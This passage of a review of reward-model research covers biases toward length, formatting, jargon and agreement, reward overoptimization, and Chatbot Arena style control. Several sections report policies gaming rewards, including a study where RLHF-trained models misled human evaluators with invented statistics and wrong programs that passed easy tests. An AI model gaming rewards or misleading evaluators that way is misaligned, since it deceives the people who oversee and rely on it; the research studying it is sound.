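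The rewriting method provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change, and they must add to the score in the same way whether or not the feature is present. Side effects such as fixing typos probably meet the first condition. The side effects of changing length are less likely to, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add an example, while a model asked to shorten it may cut something else. Two versions meant to differ only in length may therefore also differ in content.

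Reber and colleagues also tested several leading reward models of the time. The estimated effect of length was much smaller when they used double rewrites than when they simply compared long and short answers. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from relying on the simple comparison.

Formatting is easier to isolate. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an answer with headings, bold text or lists, and then remove only the formatting symbols. They checked automatically for leftover symbols and read 50 pairs of formatted and plain answers to confirm that the content hadn't changed.

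### Five features in four reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare reward models with people on the same pairs. They studied five features:

- length
- structure, meaning lists instead of prose
- jargon
- agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

Each feature had its own set of 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers generated the questions for agreement, which express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to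 remove it.

Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored both versions. All had trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Three people also judged each pair. For four of the features, these were crowdworkers who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge, so those judgements are less independent.

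Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a judge favours the version with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of the people favour different versions.

A reward model and a group of people could both have a skew of 50% and still disagree on every pair, so tests need to measure both skew and agreement on individual pairs.

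| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement | A little below people's | About 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

Some of this disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that all three people made the same choice in only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. Even a very good reward model would often differ from majorities as narrow as those for length. Noise is a weaker explanation for the difference in skew, because random votes would push the rate at which people chose the longer version towards 50%, and that rate was only about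 a third.

The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but the more important difference is that people leaned slightly against the features while the models leaned clearly towards them.

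### From the labels to the scores

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Reward models could therefore have learned to favour both features from the labels.

Part of the increase from a 65.5% preference for structure to an 89.5% one comes from the test, not from training. If two answers differ only in length, even a small length bonus decides the comparison every time, so the skew is 100%. Skew measures how often a feature decides the comparison, not how many points it adds. People's preference for structure was also stronger when little else differed between the answers.

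It is fairer to compare reward models with people on the same pairs. People mostly chose the shorter version and the models mostly chose the longer one, so the test's design can't explain the results for length. Reward models can inherit their raters' habits, but they can also come to depend on a cue that people tend to reject when they see it in isolation.

The judges in this experiment did not label the models' training data, though, and some of the Skywork data is synthetic. This matters most for jargon, where the reward models' skew of 47.5% is closer to the 54.4% in the training labels than to the 20.9% among the new judges. Part of the gap between the models and the new judges may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups of judges rather than an effect of training.

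### Where reward models and people were close

Structure had the lowest miscalibration, at about 13%. But two judges who independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement comes from human raters and reward models both usually choosing the list, so it is weak evidence that the reward models can tell when a list is appropriate.

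The reward models and people chose the version that agreed with the user at similar overall rates, but the models and the human majority still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. That is not far below the 50% on which two unrelated judges would disagree if each chose the agreeing version half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three general language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). These did not match the human rate and chose the agreeing version about 75% to 85% of the time.

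Most of those questions were matters of opinion, so an answer could agree with the user without saying anything false. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested questions with known answers in *One Bias After Another*. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then favoured the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the scores that several public reward models gave to 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

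### Why a weak regularity can dominate the score

Singhal and colleagues followed individual answer pairs through training to find out why their reward models' scores depended on length more than the labels could explain. After each pass through the data except the first, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score, and they averaged these gaps for each pair. A large positive gap means the model confidently predicts the label, and a large negative gap means it confidently predicts the opposite.

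Most gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers were close to zero, so the reward models had learned little about most of the pairs. The chosen answer was overwhelmingly the longer one in pairs with large positive gaps and usually the shorter one in pairs with large negative gaps. In these pairs, the models evidently applied the length rule confidently, whether it was right or wrong.

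Singhal and colleagues also had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and measured how strongly length correlated with reward within each set.

| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy on labels | Correlation of length with score |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the strongest correlation between length and score, even though its labels favour longer answers the least. One explanation is that the correlation also depends on how much the rest of the score varies. Suppose the score is the sum of a length bonus and an unrelated part. A correlation of 0.72 then means that length accounts for 0.72², or about 52%, of the variance in scores. If the unrelated part had twice the standard deviation and the length bonus were unchanged, the correlation would fall to 0.46. The WebGPT reward model had the lowest accuracy,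 so it may have learned little besides length.

### How few examples are enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to prefer lists and bold text. They removed every pair containing either format from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in one of these formats, always labelling the formatted answer as better. They then tested each trained model on 200 new pairs per format. An unbiased model should favour the formatted version about half the time.

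| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted ones, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists.

This was an easy case, though, because format perfectly predicted the label in the added pairs and no other pair contradicted it. Ordinary preference data contains many pairs in which the list loses, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect there. The result still shows that a reward model needs very few examples to learn a feature that is easy to detect and has no counterexamples.

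Sun and colleagues found some evidence that reward models can easily detect formatting. The internal features most closely tied to formatting were mostly in layers 1 to 3, where a model represents simple properties of the text. But their method worked well only on the first ten layers, so they didn't search the later ones.

### Reliable cues with correct labels

A model can come to depend on a cue even if every label is correct. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (November 2026), Jia and Wu fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions that had "(Reward: 5)" next to one option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. The training answer was always correct. Models trained with the high number always next to the correct option chose a wrong option on 97% to 100% of common-sense questions when the high number was next to it. Without any tags, they still answered 72% to 78% correctly,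 so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" made almost no difference.

Jia and Wu then varied how often the tag marked the correct option during training, while keeping the training answers correct. On science questions, a model trained with a tag that was right half the time followed a misplaced tag in 5.3% of cases, compared with 94.6% for a model trained with a tag that was always right. On mathematics questions, the rate of following misplaced tags rose steeply when the tag's reliability in training was around 86% to 94%, depending on the model.

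The mathematics models answered questions and were not reward models. After training with the 50% version, they could answer 81% to 87% of the questions without the tag. A learner trained only for accuracy should switch to the tag when the tag becomes more reliable than its own answers, and the models switched at roughly that point. The same reasoning could explain why reward models depend on length, even though the length rule is far less reliable than 86%. The WebGPT reward model matched only 61.5% of labels using everything it had learned, so a rule that matched 56% was not much less accurate. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

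Jia and Wu also trained one model with DPO on data in which a tag always marked the right answer. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, that option scored highest on 81% of questions with β = 0.05 and on 62% with β = 0.1. Without the tag, it scored highest on 6% and 14%. Preference training can therefore also make a model depend on a tag, at least for single-letter answers.

Language models may already have some tendency to follow the tags. A model fine-tuned on general instructions without tags still followed a misplaced one on 59.7% of questions. Training on multiple-choice questions without tags may suppress this tendency, while training with reliable tags doesn't.

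### Hedged and emphatic wording

Zhou and colleagues also ran their capital-cities test on a public reward model, using only the opening words of each answer. Plain openings, such as "It's...", scored an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic openings and −1.86 for hedged ones.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the plain and hedged averages corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain version would be preferred. This reward model's training labels leaned only slightly against hedging. However, the fragments contained no answer, so they were unlike the complete texts the model was trained on.

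Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model and four newer ones on complete answers. They compared "The answer is..." with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think...". They argue that a reward model able to judge the question should rank the answers in this order:

1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

Hedging the correct answer made the reward models less likely to score it above a plainly stated wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the older model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the newer ones. The reward models also usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard accuracy ranking of reward models, scored the hedged version higher on 0.7% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. However, one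 other model scored hedged wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time on one dataset.

Penalising a hedge can be reasonable if the reward model can't determine whether an answer is correct. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence, 53% of answers with emphatic wording were correct, compared with 32% of hedged answers. Hedging was therefore a valid cue to accuracy, but a policy can delete the hedge without correcting the answer.

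Numerical confidence ratings also affect the score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and a rating of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher rating a higher score, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. But in Zhou and colleagues' test, emphatic phrases scored below plain statements, so reward models don't give higher scores for every sign of confidence.

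### Newer reward models can penalise length

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models tended to favour longer answers, but not all reward models do. Fein and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, both averaging under 200 words. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the correct solution.

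| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it appeared to be the most accurate model when the correct solution was long. The newer models did worse with the long solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, which seems to have created a bias against it.

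These results may differ from Bharadwaj and colleagues' because of the type of question, since extra explanation adds little to a complete mathematics solution. Fein and colleagues also made the long version with a single rewrite, so changes other than length could explain some of the effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and that they level off beyond about 100 tokens. A reward model may therefore favour a longer answer to one question and a shorter answer to another, so a single test of length can't establish its general preference.

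## Training experiments: what models do with a rewarded cue

Counterfactual pairs show that a reward model gives points for a cue, but not how a policy trained against that model will change. Training might raise the policy's score in other ways, or the KL penalty might keep the policy from changing much. Researchers test this by training a policy against a reward model and comparing its answers with those of the starting model.

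### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against each of their three reward models. They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the gain at fixed length. The rest of the gain came from changes in answer length.

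Suppose the trained model's 120-token answers score no higher than the starting model's, but the trained model now mostly writes 200-token answers, which score higher. The gain at fixed length is then zero.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Total gain in reward | Gain at fixed length | Share at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
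| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, the answers more than doubled in length, and only 2% of the gain came at fixed length. That estimate is uncertain because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, which left few answers of similar length to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain at fixed length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack Exchange and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

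Stack Exchange may look better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed, so the policy had little room to write more. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical answers depend more on qualities other than length.

Length accounted for a larger share of the WebGPT policy's gain than of any other policy's, although the raters' preference for longer answers was weakest in the WebGPT data. That preference is too weak to explain the result by itself, just as it was too weak to explain the reward model's scores.

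### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward was highest when an answer exactly matched the target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. Training included the usual KL penalty. Another method, used for comparison, was to sample eight answers from the starting model and pick the longest. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, compared each method's answers with the starting model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts. The table shows how often each method won and the mean length of its answers in tokens.

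| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack Exchange | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

Training on the length-only reward reproduced essentially all of the improvement over the starting model. When Singhal and colleagues compared the resulting policy directly with the one trained on the learned reward, the length-only policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, close to a tie, but only 43% on Stack Exchange. Training on the learned reward had therefore improved technical answers in some way that rewarding length alone did not.

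The simulated annotators were probably not just choosing the longer answer. As the last column shows, the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD was longer than the length-only policy's answer but won less often, so training for length must have changed something else as well. Removing the KL penalty made the WebGPT and RLCD answers longer still, at over 160 tokens, but reduced the win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy reaches the target length by being more descriptive.

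Rewarding length can therefore help, at least up to a point. Training on the learned WebGPT reward pushed length well past that point. The resulting answers were almost twice as long as the length-only policy's but won only two percentage points more often, a difference that could be chance.

These training runs are now old. Singhal and colleagues caution that they used public datasets and a 7-billion-parameter model, so their findings may not apply to larger commercial models.

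### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues tested whether policies would exploit the formatting preferences they had planted in their reward models. They began with best-of-n, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model that had learned to favour bold text and lists. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The changes were modest because best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already writes.

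The training runs started from a Llama-3-8B model that almost never wrote bold text. Offline DPO sampled all of its answers from this model, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds and sampled new answers from the updated policy in each round.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
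|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO produced about six times as much bold text as offline DPO from the same number of prompts. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, iterative DPO was already about as biased as offline DPO was after all of them, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

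Sampling probably explains why repeated rounds of training increase bold text more than offline DPO does. Zhang and colleagues drew five answers per prompt. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text, only about 2% of prompts yield a bold answer for the reward model to favour. Once 4% of answers contain bold text, about 19% of prompts do. Each round therefore produces more bold answers to reinforce in the next, whereas offline DPO doesn't go beyond the first round.

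Zhang and colleagues argue that policies exploit formatting because it is easier to change than quality. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Scores on tests of mathematics and programming changed by less than four points in every run, while the use of bold text rose up to seventyfold. But the training prompts were mostly general requests, so there was no strong reason to expect better mathematics. The AlpacaEval win rate, which is corrected for length, rose a lot. However, the judge is a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text and lists in the same study, so some of that increase may also come from formatting.

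The effect also appeared without the planted pairs. Other researchers had earlier trained the same starting model using iterative DPO with an ordinary reward model, and the resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In the experiments so far, much of what the policies learned was to produce a cue, but they mostly still improved. With enough training, they can get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this using a "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, which avoided collecting large numbers of human labels. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against them, and checked the results with the gold model.

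The gold score at first rose along with the proxy's score, then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

gold gain = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β). With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 2.2 when the KL is about 55. At a KL of about 400, the policy is no better than the starting model, and beyond that it is worse.

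A developer can't easily predict this peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no explicit rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The gold model may also reward some of the same features as the proxy. If both reward length, padding raises both scores and the experiment understates the damage.

The 2024 study found the same curve for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. It also found that smaller policies, and policies with a tighter KL limit, relied more on simple features such as length. Experiments on small models may therefore exaggerate how much a larger policy would pad its answers, and they provide less evidence about whether it would exploit something harder to notice.

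The pattern still appears in some recent experiments, but not all. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), PPO against a standard reward model slowly raised the gold score and then lowered it. With a stronger model and prompts from outside the reward model's training distribution, the gold score did not clearly decline.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a newer kind of reward, which scores answers by how well they meet a written list of criteria. On difficult medical questions outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A policy can evidently exploit rewards other than a single score learned from raters' choices.

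### Answers that persuade human evaluators

A gold model can't show whether people would notice that the answers had become worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a policy's answers before and after PPO, on tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically run two or three simple tests on a program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

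Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the changes with training. "Wrong answers accepted" covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
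|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by evaluators | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators didn't put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

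The model gave bad arguments for wrong answers both before and after training, but they were harder to spot after training. The starting model sometimes defended one option and ended up supporting the other. The trained model stuck to one option and backed it with invented statistics or selected quotations. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although those tests played no part in training. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

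The programming task is close to a direct test of a one-cue rule. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Passing a few easy tests is a sensible cue for correctness when the program's writer is trying to solve the whole problem. Rewarding that cue in training made it less informative, and the evaluators had little other evidence to use.

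When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the policies became more accurate and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reported serious problems. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

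Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen says the information was deliberately limited because the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in deciding which argument was right, and that Wen's paper never mentions that the passage was shortened.

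The criticism is convincing for the reading task, where the results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They still show what can happen when a reward model has no access to the facts and can score only the presentation. A developer could create a milder version of this problem by using raters who have no time to check sources.

The programming results are less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the reward was deliberately incomplete, and nobody has rerun this task with the problems fixed. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation for either task, so we don't know how people would judge answers from a corrected run.

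### Runs with newer models

Reinforcement learning still makes newer models' answers longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO and with a version that reduced the reward for longer answers. The second version kept the gains in reward but used significantly fewer tokens, so much of the length that standard GRPO added was apparently unnecessary.

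Answers can also get longer during training for reasons other than raters' or a reward model's preference for length. Li and colleagues note that policies also write more when a program checks their answers, because extra reasoning can slightly improve the chance of being right. The training algorithm can also affect length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO made a model's answers longer, while a related algorithm, GSPO, made them shorter under otherwise identical settings. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so a bad answer of 1,000 tokens gets half as much penalty per token as an equally bad one of 500.

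Confidence gives a different result. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports GRPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. After 600 steps, the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions were both about the same as before training, although confidence did rise when the researchers added a penalty for length. Several of the reward models in the earlier tests favoured answers that sounded or claimed to be certain, but such a preference is not enough to predict what a policy will do.

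The kind of feedback used to train a reward model may also matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared a reward model trained only on which answer was better with one that also learned from people's written feedback. After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy trained with the second reward model gave shorter answers, and its win rates were about 13 points higher on average. Four language models judged the answers, so people might not have preferred them by as much. But the result fits the idea that a choice alone doesn't show why an answer was better, so a reward model can easily learn to favor length.

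Developers still need these training runs because the reward model that best predicts labels may not produce the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out their judgements. Those that reasoned before judging were more accurate on fixed test pairs but usually produced worse policies, as scored by a learned gold model. Partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones. Larger reward models helped, even when they were bigger than the policy.

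## Evidence from public leaderboards and deployed chatbots

In the training experiments, researchers chose the reward, but outside the laboratory, AI companies compete for the approval of ordinary users. One of the largest public records of that approval is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It began as a research project at Berkeley and later became LMArena, then Arena.

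*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. This means voters can't simply favour a brand. They also judge answers to their own questions, but they don't have to check the answers, and the site doesn't tell them which one was correct.

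Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated on the Arena's scores. Companies therefore have a strong reason to produce any cue that wins votes.

### Adding style to the ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. In 2024, the researchers who ran the site added *style control*, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains. For a single style feature, the formula becomes

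P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ × z)

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects the vote. For length,

z = normalised (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so before normalisation a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates every β and γ together from the votes, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the β values. The ranking therefore estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

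LMSYS controlled for length and for the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The table shows the estimated γ for each feature.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length was the dominant style factor. If each feature is normalised by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer wins 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

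### Five models in sixth place

Models can share a rank on the leaderboard if the votes don't clearly separate them. Before LMSYS controlled for style, five of the models it listed were tied for sixth place.

| Model | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
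| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini kept up with much larger ones partly through style. LMSYS says Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall with both style controls applied. On a subset of hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

Length can have a large coefficient without explaining every model's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length, but to eighth when it controlled only for formatting. The size of the correction depends on both how much voters respond to a feature and how unusual a model's style is.

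### Cheerful answers and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression. A language model rated each response's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

Those percentages don't account for which models wrote the responses. In the full regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, so there is no sign that emoji won votes by themselves.

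Users didn't always prefer a pleasant tone. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh answer.

One of LMArena's examples shows why tone is hard to isolate. A user says that Sally has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, and asks how many sisters Sally has. The example of a negative response is slightly dismissive and concludes that she has seven, when the correct answer is one. A voter might reject this response for its tone, but the wrong arithmetic is a better reason to reject it, and the regression doesn't measure arithmetic.

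### Citations and waiting time

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied chatbots that search the web. They collected 12,652 votes on the Arena site between March and May 2025. Voters tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. They conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users. The researchers who voted on SciArena, by contrast, tended to reject answers with irrelevant or contradictory citations.

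There are other explanations for the Search Arena result. An answer that makes more claims will tend to have more citations of every kind, so the number of irrelevant citations may partly measure how much the answer covers. Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect, whereas a user who only counted citations would reward those too. (That estimate may just be imprecise.)

Users also seem to value length less when a question needs less explanation. On questions that only required looking up a fact, the length coefficient was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. This is what one would expect if users value length partly for the information it brings.

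In a comparison closer to an experiment, Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on Arena's ordinary chat site, hiding the search version's citations. The search version won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties, so there was no detectable difference overall. But users significantly preferred it on factual questions, which suggests that search improved those answers noticeably even without visible citations.

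Users of a second platform, who compare models during ordinary conversations, also prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. After a correction for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that users may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But slower models may write better answers in ways the regression doesn't account for. Waiting time would be unusually easy to test, because a website could delay some answers at random without changing their text.

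### Why random pairing isn't enough

Arena chooses the competing models at random, and Miroyan and colleagues also randomised which answer appeared on the left. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't randomise the length of an answer, which depends on the model and the prompt.

Style control deals with part of this problem. The regression gives each model its own strength coefficient, β, which separates a wordy model's general strength from the effect of length. It estimates that effect mainly from how votes between the same models change with the difference in length. But as in the preference datasets, a longer answer may still win because of what it contains.

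LMSYS acknowledged from the start that its analysis was "still observational" and warned of a possible "positive correlation between length and substantive quality". It gave the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better. The researchers said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. LMArena gave the same warning about tone in 2025, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

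Style control can rank wordy models too low, because it also discounts length that comes from useful explanation. The original ranking has the opposite error when the extra length is padding. The correct ranking probably lies between the two, but the votes aren't enough to determine where.

### Style on the leaderboard in late 2026

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of the leaderboard data. *Chatbot Arena*, from the independent tracker LLM Reference, listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in October 2026.

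On October 22, only 37 points separated Gemini 4 Argon in first place on the leaderboard from GPT-6.1 Sol in 27th, so even a small correction for length could change a model's rank. The 2024 length coefficient implies that one standard deviation of extra length is worth about 43 points, although two models' average answer lengths probably differ by less than one standard deviation.

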